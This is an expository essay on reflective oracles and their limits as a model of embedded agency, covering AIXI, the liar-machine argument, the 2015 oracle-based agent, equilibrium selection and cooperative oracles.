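# Limits of reflective oracles as a model of embedded agency

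## Agents inside their world, and what a reflective oracle is

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about computer programs, including programs that consult the same device while they run. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced it in *Reflective Oracles* to fill a gap in the theory of rational choice. That theory describes a perfect Bayesian reasoner, an agent that assigns a probability to every way the world might be, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and works out exactly what each of its actions would lead to in each possible world. The description becomes inconsistent when the world contains the reasoner itself or another reasoner just as capable, and a reflective oracle makes it consistent again. Researchers disagree about how much this explains, because no physical agent has such an oracle and a theory of agents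 inside the world was supposed to do without some of the oracle's idealisations.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

The usual ideal of a rational learner is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI sends an action and its environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning all programs that could turn its actions into those observations and rewards. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, so simpler environments count for more. After each step, AIXI lowers the weight of the programs that fit the record badly. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest future reward, averaged over the programs according to their weights.

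AIXI is outside the environment it learns about. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons. Nothing that happens in the game can change how the player chooses. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, call such an agent dualistic. It interacts with its environment only through fixed input and output channels, and it is large enough to model that entire environment and every other one it might be in.

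An embedded agent is a part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such agents:

- they have no clean input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their world;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of the same kind of parts as the rest of the world.

All four appear in an example that Wyeth (2025) gives in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* and credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up the site of a nuclear accident, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its memory, making it do things it never decided to do. The radiation can affect the robot without going through its sensors because the robot's circuits are matter like everything else in the room. To see the danger, the robot would have to predict its own behaviour, using a computer far too small to model the site in full. AIXI, in the same position,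 treats its future actions as something it will control, so it would keep going back into the room, expecting each time to act as planned.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four features as separate problems. For instance, an agent can improve itself because it has parts. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel is.

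The dualistic picture also assumes realizability and logical omniscience. Realizability means that the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses. A gambler who considers only coins that land heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time satisfies this assumption if the coin is fair, but not if it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Logical omniscience means that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs without having to compute it. A logically omniscient player who has learned the rules of chess already knows whether White can force a win.

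Realizability fails for AIXI when its world contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is far from computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces guesses that converge to it, with no known bound on how long this takes. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever halts by starting with "no", running the other program, and changing the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess is eventually right, but while it is "no", nobody can tell whether it is final. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit computable, although a version that settles for nearly optimal choices is. A world with an AIXI in it is therefore missing from AIXI's list of computable environments. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the theorem that normally guarantees that AIXI's predictions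 converge to the truth then no longer applies.

Game theorists call realizability among players a "grain of truth". A player's beliefs contain one if they give some positive probability to the strategies that the other players actually follow. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who allows one chance in a thousand that her opponent always copies her last move has a grain of truth if that is what the opponent does. If a player's beliefs lack a grain of truth, adding the missing strategy to those she considers possible tends not to fix the problem, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. The addition changes her beliefs, which changes her best strategy, and her opponent may not have considered that new strategy possible. Demski and Garrabrant accordingly distinguish this setting from that of a single learner, where realizability may be unrealistic but can usually be assumed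 without contradiction. Among players who reason about each other, the assumption itself can be inconsistent.

### Programs that predict each other

The game of Matching Pennies shows how the inconsistency arises. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each can read the other's source code. Suppose each predicts the other perfectly, and the first player chooses heads. The second player foresees this and chooses tails. The first player foresees that and also chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it chooses heads. Assuming that the first player chooses tails leads to the same kind of contradiction.

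If two players are programs that each simulate the other before choosing a move, neither will ever choose. Program A simulates program B to find B's move, but the simulated B then simulates A, which simulates another B, and so on. No copy reaches the line that chooses its move, however fast the hardware, because each can't continue until the copy inside it finishes.

Classical game theory avoids the regress by letting players randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium has both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues object that this treats players as special, because a game-theoretic problem explicitly lists its players, whereas in the real world players are ordinary physical objects like rocks and clouds. The equilibrium concept also doesn't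 explain how a program that studies its surroundings, including its opponent, would arrive at the probability of 1/2.

Another possible remedy is a halting oracle, an imaginary black box that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this, but a theorist can still suppose that the box exists. To learn the move of an ordinary program B without getting stuck, A can ask the box about a modified program that runs B and stops only if B chooses heads. But B has the box as well, and the box covers only programs that do not use it. If it also covered programs that use it, such a program could ask whether it would itself stop, and then do the opposite of what the box predicted.

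A stronger oracle can predict machines that use the halting oracle, a still stronger one can predict machines that use that oracle, and so on without end. Every predictor in this hierarchy is at least one level above what it predicts, so two players on the same level can never both predict each other. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same obstruction for pure prediction, where nobody acts. For any deterministic oracle, the best predictor of processes that use it is not computable with that oracle. A more powerful oracle makes this predictor computable, but it also enlarges the class of processes to be predicted, and the best predictor for the larger class is not computable with the new oracle.

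Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, considered a weaker box. It reports a program's output, 0 or 1, if the program stops, and may return either digit if the program runs forever. This box also fails, because a program can query the box about its own output and then return the other digit. Such a program always stops, so the box has to report its output correctly, but whichever digit the box reports will be wrong. This argument assumes that the box gives the same definite reply every time, which a reflective oracle does not have to do.

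### The definition

An oracle machine is a program that can flip coins and query an oracle. A query to a reflective oracle has three parts: an oracle machine T, an input x (typically the history so far, written as a string of 0s and 1s), and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. The question is, roughly, whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, and the oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. It may answer at random, using fresh randomness for each call.

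Write P(T(x) = 1) for the probability that T outputs 1 on input x when T's own questions go to this same oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call the oracle reflective if two conditions hold for every query (T, x, p):

- if P(T(x) = 1) > p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty;
- if P(T(x) = 0) > 1 − p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

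For a machine that always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the second condition applies exactly when its probability of outputting 1 is below p. The oracle must therefore answer correctly unless p equals that probability, in which case it can give either answer.

These yes-or-no answers are enough to determine a probability to any desired precision. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle answers 1 at threshold 1/2, 0 at 3/4, 1 at 5/8 and 1 at 11/16, so four questions place the probability between 0.6875 and 0.75. Each further question halves the interval. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that this search uses only the machine's description and never runs the machine. This is how the oracle avoids the endless stack of simulations.

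### The liar machine

It is not obvious that any oracle can satisfy the definition, because a machine's behaviour depends on the oracle's answers, and those answers have to be correct about the machine's behaviour. The natural test is a machine built to make the oracle wrong.

Let L be the machine that asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs 1 minus the answer. L can ask about itself because a standard programming technique, quining, gives a program access to its own source code. This is a computational version of the liar paradox, "This sentence is false." Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to L's question. L outputs 1 exactly when the answer is 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − a and 0 with probability a. There are three cases.

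- If a < 1/2, then L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must therefore answer 1 with certainty, so a = 1, a contradiction.
- If a > 1/2, then L outputs 0 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must therefore answer 0 with certainty, so a = 0, again a contradiction.
- If a = 1/2, then L outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The threshold and the probability coincide, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer by tossing a fair coin.

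Only the last case is possible, so every reflective oracle answers 1 to L's question with probability 1/2. This probability depends on the threshold in the question. If the threshold were 0.9 instead, the same reasoning would force the oracle to answer 1 with probability 0.1, and L would output 1 with probability 0.9.

The oracle is never mistaken about L in either version, because its definition lets it give either answer at the boundary. Wyeth and colleagues add that randomising keeps a program from determining the boundary value exactly. A program can narrow the value to smaller and smaller intervals, but it would need the exact value to build a contradiction.

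Matching Pennies is in effect a liar machine split between two programs, one trying to match the other's choice and the other trying to differ. An agent built on the oracle asks it which of two actions has the higher payoff. If the oracle's answers made either player favour one side of the coin, the other player would always choose the side that wins against it, and the first player would then do better by switching. The answers are consistent only if both players choose heads with probability 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium, and the randomness comes from the oracle's own coin tosses.

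For other machines, the definition allows more than one value of a. If L instead outputs the oracle's answer unaltered, it outputs 1 with probability a, and the definition is satisfied when a is 0, 1/2 or 1. An oracle that always answers 1 is right because L then always outputs 1, and likewise for 0. Reflective oracles exist for all three values, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

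### Machines that never halt

Some oracle machines can run forever without producing an output. For example, a machine might output 1 with probability 0.3, output 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stop. The definition requires the answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and the answer 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it requires neither answer for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5.

Leike and colleagues let the oracle give any answer in this middle region, at random if necessary. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, which Kusum adopts. It requires a single cut-off q, in this example from 0.3 to 0.5, such that the oracle answers 1 for every threshold below q and 0 for every threshold above it, and may randomise only at q itself. If q is 0.4, the oracle treats the machine as though it output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, in effect splitting the missing probability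 of 0.2 evenly between the two outputs.

Kusum calls the result the completion of the machine. Completion turns every oracle machine, even one that never outputs anything, into a forecaster whose probabilities add up to one. This matters for Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, which weighs every program that might have produced the data. Ordinary Solomonoff induction is not computable because some of those programs may get stuck. With a reflective oracle, a predictor that takes account of all completed oracle machines is itself one of them, so it can be among its own hypotheses, unlike AIXI.

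Completion loses information. A user cannot distinguish the machine above from one that always stops and outputs 1 with probability 0.4 using the oracle's answers alone. Leike and colleagues proved a related result, that no procedure turns reflective oracles in general into halting oracles.

### Existence and computability

Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, using a fixed-point argument closely related to the one for Nash equilibria, but their proof gave no way to construct one. A year later, Leike and colleagues gave a construction and showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, though none is computable. A program can therefore approach the answers of a suitably chosen oracle through a series of guesses, but anyone who stops it early gets a provisional answer and cannot, in general, know how far off it is.

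Wyeth and Hutter count limit computability as a strong point in favour of the approach, since AIXI without approximation is not limit computable. They also name as a serious limitation that an agent with a reflective oracle still has unlimited computation. There are four objections to the reflective oracle as a model of embedded agency. First, the agent's guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true world must be among its hypotheses, even if these now include everything that an oracle machine can generate. Second, unlimited computation makes the agent logically omniscient, because it can learn what any hypothesis implies by querying the oracle, which uses none of its resources. Third, the agent has to be as powerful as the world that contains it, while a real agent is a small part of its world. Fourth, where several patterns of behaviour are self-consistent, the oracle the agents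 happen to have, rather than their own reasoning, determines which one they follow.

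## The 2015 model and what its authors set aside

Reflective oracles were meant from the start for agents that have to choose well in a world they are part of. *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014), posted on a research forum, presented the first version, in which the oracle answered questions about sentences of set theory. Christiano suggested in a comment that computer scientists would find programs easier to follow, so the paper that Fallenstein and colleagues wrote the next year builds its agent from a few short programs.

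### How the agent chooses

The world program, W, simulates everything that happens in the agent's world and returns a description of the outcome. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W first picks one at random according to the agent's probabilities, then runs it. The agent is also a program, A, which W runs at the point where the agent acts. In the paper's example, the agent receives $20 if A returns 0 and $15 if A returns 1.

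To choose well, the agent needs to know what each action would lead to, including the actions it will not take. A second program, C, gives these outcomes. In the example, C(0), the outcome of action 0, is $20, and C(1), the outcome of action 1, is $15. C follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. If the agent is a robot in a simulated world, C(1) is the result of overwriting the signal that leaves the robot's decision-making component with a 1 and letting the simulation continue. The only formal requirement is that C and W give the same outcome for the action the agent actually takes.

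The agent can't compare its actions by running C many times and averaging the results, because C may contain other agents that simulate it in turn. The construction therefore turns the comparison into a question about a probability. A utility function u gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1, and a comparison machine, E, runs C(0) and C(1) once each and then outputs 1 with probability

(u(C(1)) − u(C(0)) + 1) / 2.

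This amounts to tossing a coin that is fair if the two actions are equally good and biased towards the better one if they are not. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and takes the answer as its action. Its entire program is the single oracle call A = O(E, 1/2).

Suppose $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20. If the payoffs were swapped, the probability would be 0.625 and the oracle would have to answer 1. If the payoffs were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle could give either answer, which does no harm because neither action is better.

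The same question works when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose action 0 still gives utility 0.75, and action 1 is a gamble that gives 1 or 0.25 with equal probability. E outputs 1 with probability 0.625 when the gamble succeeds and 0.25 when it fails, so the overall probability is 0.4375. The agent declines the gamble, which is the right choice because the gamble's average utility is only 0.625. The probability that the agent asks about depends on this average, although no program in the model calculates it.

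Fallenstein and colleagues prove that A picks an action with the highest expected utility exactly when the oracle satisfies its definition for this one question. An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then the winner with the third, and so on. The world may also contain other agents of the same kind, because each makes its oracle call and stops without having to wait for another to finish computing. Agents that interact in this way play a Nash equilibrium.

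### What the modeller has to supply

The agent's program is so short because the construction takes four things as given:

- The laws of physics can be written as an oracle machine that uses the agent's own oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest imagining a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules, in which some of the rules call the oracle.
- The agent's goals are a lookup table that lists a utility for every outcome, and C always stops (with probability 1) and returns an outcome on the list.
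- W has a marked point at which the agent's action enters.
- C gives the right outcomes for actions the agent never takes.

The lookup table avoids a problem that Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis. People value things like families and friendships, which physics describes only as arrangements of particles. An agent that adopts a better theory of the world may no longer find in it the things it was supposed to care about. This can't happen in the 2015 model, because W outputs outcomes in the same terms the table uses.

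The marked point matters more. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can imagine putting a different agent into a decision problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes. They consider this division most of the work of solving the problem. It is easy for the person who writes the problem down, but the agent inside can't view the problem from outside, since it will take only one action and can't observe what the others would have led to.

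C matters most, but the construction requires only that it agree with W about the action the agent takes. Suppose the modeller of the $20 or $15 world mistakenly writes C(0) = $0, with utility 0. E now outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.875, so the agent takes action 1 and receives $15. C(1) is also $15, so C meets the requirement, and the oracle has answered its question correctly. The agent has still given up $5. Repeating the choice would not expose the error, because the agent never tries action 0.

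Agents that work out the consequences of their actions for themselves can fall into the same trap. Demski and Garrabrant show this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent has its own source code and that of its world, and it searches for proofs about what each action would bring. One version of this agent, given enough time, proves that it would get nothing if it took the $10, and so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because logic counts any statement "if I take the $10, then ..." as true when the agent does not take the $10, and finding the proof is what makes the agent take the $5. The oracle-based agent avoids this only because someone outside its world has written C correctly.

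What counts as correct is disputed. Suppose two copies of the agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets utility 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Causal decision theory changes one copy's action while holding the other's fixed, so defecting always gains 0.25, E outputs 1 (for "defect") with probability 0.625, and both copies defect. A modeller who thinks that identical programs will choose alike could instead write a C in which both actions change together. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.25, and both copies cooperate.

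Fallenstein confirmed in 2014 that the causal version defects, but added that this was not meant as a recommendation. Taylor, writing as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, lists an early attempt at the alternative and calls it unsatisfactory because the agent treats its decision as determining only what its exact copies do. The oracle is compatible with both versions of C, so it can't determine which one a rational agent should use.

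### How embedded the agent is

The 2015 model fully captures the last of Demski and Garrabrant's four features of embedded agents, that the agent is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The agent, its rivals and the rocks around them are all pieces of one program, and the agent reasons about them all in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant credit reflective oracles with this.

The agent in this model can reason about itself, since its question to the oracle may be about a world that contains it. But it can't improve itself, because its program is fixed and makes only one choice. Even if it could, unlimited computation would leave it little to improve. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how even the later version of AIXI with a reflective oracle would treat repeated self-improvement.

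The other two features are missing. The action leaves the agent through a single clean channel, the marked point in W. The agent has no input channel, since it decides once and learns nothing. A 2016 theorem about agents in unknown worlds later filled this gap. The modeller can include radiation that corrupts a robot's memory only by writing it into C, as something that happens to the action after A has returned it. The agent is also not smaller than its world in any sense that limits its reasoning, because one question to the oracle gives it information that W may need an entire simulated history to produce.

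### The case for the idealisation

On their first page, Fallenstein and colleagues call the perfect Bayesian reasoner unrealistic, because real agents decide with finite resources. They defend it as a first approximation that is simple enough to analyse and that underlies much of statistics, economics and computer science. They also have a more specific reason for putting such a reasoner inside its world, which is that studying it might help to show which features of real agents come from bounded reasoning and which come from being part of the world. Real agents differ from AIXI in having both limited computing power and no clean boundary with their surroundings, while this reasoner has unlimited computing power and differs only in lacking the boundary. Fallenstein had made the general point in 2014 that an idealised model leaves out complications that don't matter to the problem and lets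 us see which aspect of reality each of the others comes from.

The 2015 model departed from earlier work on embedded agents. Fallenstein and colleagues call these agents "space-time embedded intelligence", a term from Orseau and Ring's *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). Orseau and Ring wanted a practical theory that accounted for real-world constraints and whose solution could run on a computer.

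A forum article on the method, *unbounded analysis*, makes a broader case for starting without limits on computing power. It argues that anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with less, and is probably confused about what the problem requires. The article imagines Edgar Allan Poe trying to write a chess program. A faster machine would not have helped him, because he did not yet have the idea of a search tree, which sets out every possible move, every reply to it, and so on.

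The argument works very well for one problem. In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal, because a machine cannot perfectly predict its opponents while also playing against them. More computing power would not help, since two programs that simulate each other get stuck on any hardware, so the difficulty must come from their being in the same world. The oracle shows that players who share a world can still predict each other, provided that they predict the probabilities of each other's moves and not the exact moves. A model of bounded agents would have mixed the effects of limited computing power with those of sharing a world, and it is hard to see how anyone could have separated them.

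The problem of untaken actions ought to be an equally good subject for an unbounded model. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, it arises even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum of money, and dropping logical omniscience does not remove it. It is therefore a difficulty of being embedded, which is what the idealisation was supposed to isolate. Yet the 2015 model leaves it out, because the modeller supplies C. The authors' defence justifies giving the agent unlimited computation but not giving it C, which is a separate assumption and removes part of what they set out to study.

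Nostalgebraist makes a broader objection in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, an essay that began as a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, a forum post in the series on embedded agency. The essay argues that under theories of ideal rationality, an agent typically searches through all the strategies that real agents could carry out and picks the best. Real agents usually can't carry out that search. Any good practical method, such as averaging over several models, is already part of some strategy being searched, so the theory adds only the benefit of a search that nobody can perform. A good real agent doesn't approximate the ideal either. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consults every chess player alive and weighs their advice by their records, but isn't doing a rough version of that.

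Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* also answered with chess. Searching the full tree of moves would give perfect play but takes far too much computation, while searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works decently. nostalgebraist replied that one ideal can have many shortened versions, some good and some bad, and that the ideal doesn't explain the difference. Two series that converge to π illustrate this. After ten terms, one is still off by about 0.1 and the other by less than 0.001.

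The oracle-based agent avoids part of this objection because it is itself an oracle machine, so it belongs to the class of agents it reasons about. But nobody can build an agent in that class, so the objection still applies to using the model as a guide to designing real agents. It has little force against using the model to explain how equally powerful agents can predict each other at all.

Chess also differs from embedded agency in a way that matters for the authors' defence, because unlimited computing power doesn't change a chess player's board or rules. The perfect solution therefore also solves the ordinary player's problem. An embedded agent, however, is part of its own problem, and Fallenstein and colleagues had to write the oracle into the laws of physics to give the agent access to it. This created a different world, which is one reason Wyeth later worried that a theory of unbounded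 embedded agents might be a theory of nothing.

Some difficulties disappear for an agent with a reflective oracle. A mathematician who wonders whether a very large number is prime, and whether finding out is worth a day's work, needs a sensible degree of confidence before she has done the calculation and a way to decide which calculations to do. An agent with a reflective oracle can just ask the oracle, so the model contains no ideal answer to her problem that she could try to approximate. Demski and Garrabrant side with theorists against programmers who complain that a model could never run, but they make an exception for this kind of case. They write that what makes a model intractable sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it is meant to explain. Fallenstein and colleagues conceded much the same in a July 2015 talk, where they said that real systems that predict other predictors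 will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts.

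## Which equilibrium the oracle picks

An agent with a reflective oracle can learn the exact probability of every move its rivals might make. These probabilities are correct, but they depend on the oracle. The definition allows many different oracles, and under another one, other probabilities might have been correct.

The simplest example is S, the variant of the liar machine that outputs the oracle's answer about itself unaltered. The oracle may answer 1 to S's question with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, because each of these is consistent with the output it produces. No other probability is consistent. If the oracle answered 1 with probability 0.7, for example, S would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Banks can be in the same position as S. If all the depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but the same bank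 survives if they all expect it to survive.

### From oracles to equilibria and back

Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that the same freedom exists in games. Each of their agents asks the oracle which of its two actions is better and acts on the answer. The agents' probabilities of choosing each action form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the definition of a reflective oracle on those questions. A reflective oracle meets it on every question, so it always produces a Nash equilibrium.

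Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. This follows from a stronger form of the existence proof, which shows that we can fix the oracle's answers to some questions any way we like and still find answers to the others that satisfy the definition. Given a Nash equilibrium, we can fix the answers to the agents' own questions so that each agent acts with its equilibrium probability, then fill in the rest. The fixed answers also satisfy the definition because the agents are playing an equilibrium.

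In an example game, two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 1, 0.5 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If the other player chooses 1 with probability q, the expected payoff is q for choosing 1 and 0.5(1 − q) for choosing 0. The comparison machine that each agent asks the oracle about outputs 1 with probability (q − 0.5(1 − q) + 1)/2 = 0.25 + 0.75q. Three values of q are consistent with the oracle's definition.

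| Probability that each player chooses 1 | Probability that the comparison machine outputs 1 | Oracle's answer | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | always 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | always 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 with probability 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the last row, the players make different choices 4/9 of the time, so they do worse than if they had both chosen the inferior option.

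Nothing in the definition favours the first row. An agent in the second row makes no mistake, since 0 is the best reply to a player who chooses 0. It also cannot move itself and its partner to the first row, because its entire program is one question to the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to turn questions for an oracle into a game. This works for any finite set of questions about machines that ask only questions in the set, and only a limited number of times. For the machine S, the game has three players. The first player gets 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, the first player gets 1 if the second player also chooses 1, and 0 otherwise. The second and third players play a variant of Matching Pennies that makes the second choose 1 with the same probability as the first. In equilibrium, the first player chooses 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, which are the same values that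 the oracle may use for S. Choosing an oracle for questions like these is the same problem as choosing an equilibrium.

The arbitrariness shows up in the construction Leike and colleagues used to show that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Their program works through a list of all possible questions. At stage k it has rough answers to the first k questions, which it checks by running the machines concerned for k steps. It then looks for a way to answer one more question and make the earlier answers more precise. If it finds several, it may pick any of them, and if it finds none, it backtracks. Suppose the list begins with the questions from the coordination game. Both agents choose 0 if the program tries low probabilities first, and 1 if it tries high ones first.

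### One oracle for everyone

The two players end up in the same row of the table because they consult the same oracle and so share the probabilities with which it answers. They do not share its coin tosses, since the oracle randomises afresh for every call.

Suppose instead that the first player has an oracle from the first row and the second player one from the second row. The first chooses 1, the second chooses 0, and both get nothing. Each oracle is reflective, since it answers correctly about every machine that consults it, but it is wrong about the other player because that player consults a different oracle. The theorem that such agents play a Nash equilibrium therefore assumes that they already agree on which equilibrium to play.

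Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and concede that it is hard to see how to justify it. They raise this problem when asking whether the theory could apply to people. People should assume that others have roughly as much computing power as they do, and because that power is limited, any chain of "she thinks that I think" has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops, but the model also requires it to stop in the same way for everyone.

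Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption reasonable in a few cases. An agent that predicts its own future behaviour can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings. The surroundings need not contain an oracle, as long as some oracle machine could have generated them. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the subagents that make up a single mind, might share an oracle. Self-prediction is the strongest case, because no second party has to agree to anything. A culture settles some coordination problems in familiar situations, such as which side of the road to drive on, whereas a shared reflective oracle settles every game its users could ever play, including ones none of them has encountered.

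Reflective oracles can also differ in much more than which equilibrium they pick. A machine that runs forever without consulting the oracle outputs nothing, so the definition allows the oracle to assign it any output probabilities, chosen separately for every possible history. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that any probability measure (any consistent way of assigning probabilities to sequences of symbols) is computable with some reflective oracle. One such oracle encodes a complete list of which ordinary programs halt in its answers about a machine that outputs nothing. This is compatible with the theorem that no single procedure turns every reflective oracle into a halting oracle, because most reflective oracles don't have the list in that place.

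No single oracle makes every measure computable, because there are more measures than machines. Two agents with different oracles may therefore be able to predict different patterns. Any measure that an ordinary program can calculate to any desired precision is computable with every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether this holds for any other measure.

A stricter definition can't simply remove this freedom. Suppose it required the oracle to split a machine's missing probability evenly between 0 and 1. Now consider a machine that repeatedly queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 3/4, and that stops and outputs 1 the first time the answer is 0. If the oracle answered 0 with any positive probability, the machine would be certain to stop and output 1, so 0 would be the wrong answer. The oracle must therefore always answer 1, and the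 machine never stops. But an even split would give the machine probability 1/2 of outputting 1, which is below 3/4, so the oracle would have to answer 0. The even-split rule is therefore contradictory, while the actual definition lets the oracle treat this machine as though it usually output 1.

### How the oracle makes payoffs tie

The same freedom keeps a well-known impossibility result from applying to the theory. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) studied players who meet repeatedly and are uncertain about each other's payoffs. They proved that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. A player acts on a prediction about her opponent, who sees what she did and may change his behaviour, making her prediction wrong. Foster and Young show that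 players' predicted probabilities are far from the true ones a positive fraction of the time. Leike and colleagues nevertheless proved in 2016 that agents with a reflective oracle can learn to predict each other.

Matching Pennies illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, changes the payoffs, so that the first player gets 1.02 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. She is willing to randomise only if she expects the same payoff from each, which requires her to believe that her opponent chooses heads with probability exactly 1/2.02, or about 0.495. With probability 1, the belief she forms by watching him differs from that number, so she plays one side for certain, and by the same argument so does he. One of them must then lose, and that player has either predicted the other's choice correctly and knowingly chosen the losing side,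 which is irrational, or failed to learn what the other would do.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) answers that the oracle can make the two values equal. Wyeth and colleagues repeat this answer and also give a simpler one. The theory covers only countably many strategies and games, since each corresponds to an oracle machine, so nobody can shift the payoffs by an arbitrary real number. This simpler answer shows that the theorem's conditions do not hold, but it does not explain how the agents come to be exactly indifferent.

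The oracle can create a tie through the way it completes machines that fail to halt. An agent's prediction is an average over all oracle machines, including many that sometimes don't halt. Suppose that machines that always halt carry 90 per cent of the first player's weight and together predict heads with probability 0.52, while machines that never output anything carry the other 10 per cent. If the oracle completes the latter so that they predict heads with probability c, her overall prediction is 0.468 + 0.1c. When c is 0.27, her prediction is 0.495, and both sides of the coin are worth the same to her. The oracle can do this separately for every history, so it can create a tie in every round.

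Foster and Young's result was about players who can rely only on each other's observed actions. Players who share a reflective oracle have more, because the oracle adjusts what both believe until the values tie. The escape from Foster and Young's conclusion is therefore mathematically legitimate, but much less useful as an account of how separate agents learn to predict each other. A better definition also could not remove the arbitrariness without affecting the rest of the theory, because the agents can randomise only if the oracle is free to set these numbers.

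### Cooperative oracles

If many oracles satisfy the definition, one remedy is to add a rule for choosing among them. Garrabrant's (2017) *Cooperative Oracles*, a series of forum posts based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposes such a rule. Each machine has a utility function, perhaps written as a comment in its source code. The rule selects something like a Pareto optimum among the reflective oracles, meaning one where no machine can be made better off without making another worse off.

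The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose each player's program cooperates with the same probability as the other player. Any shared probability p is then consistent, and it gives each player a payoff of p. So there is a reflective oracle for every p from 0 (mutual defection) to 1 (full cooperation). Garrabrant's rule selects full cooperation.

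The rule only chooses among self-consistent outcomes, in which the machines follow their source code and the oracle answers correctly about them. In the coordination game, it selects the first row of the table because both players get more there than in either of the other rows. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents of the 2015 kind both defect under every reflective oracle, so the rule has no other outcome to select.

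The second post of *Cooperative Oracles* extends the idea to players who disagree about what is fair. Each player names the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, and the rule picks a Pareto optimum among the outcomes that everyone accepts. In one example, each player thinks it should cooperate 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, for payoffs of 1.1 to itself and 0.8 to the other. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to fall 0.1 units below 0.8. These demands conflict, but the best outcome acceptable to both still gives each about 0.77, compared with 1 for full cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

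Plain Pareto optimality cannot single out an oracle once all machines are included, because every oracle then counts as optimal. For every machine with a utility function there is another with the opposite one, so any change that helps the first hurts the second. A single spectator who wants the two prisoners to do badly is enough to prevent this criterion from selecting cooperation, even if the spectator has no moves.

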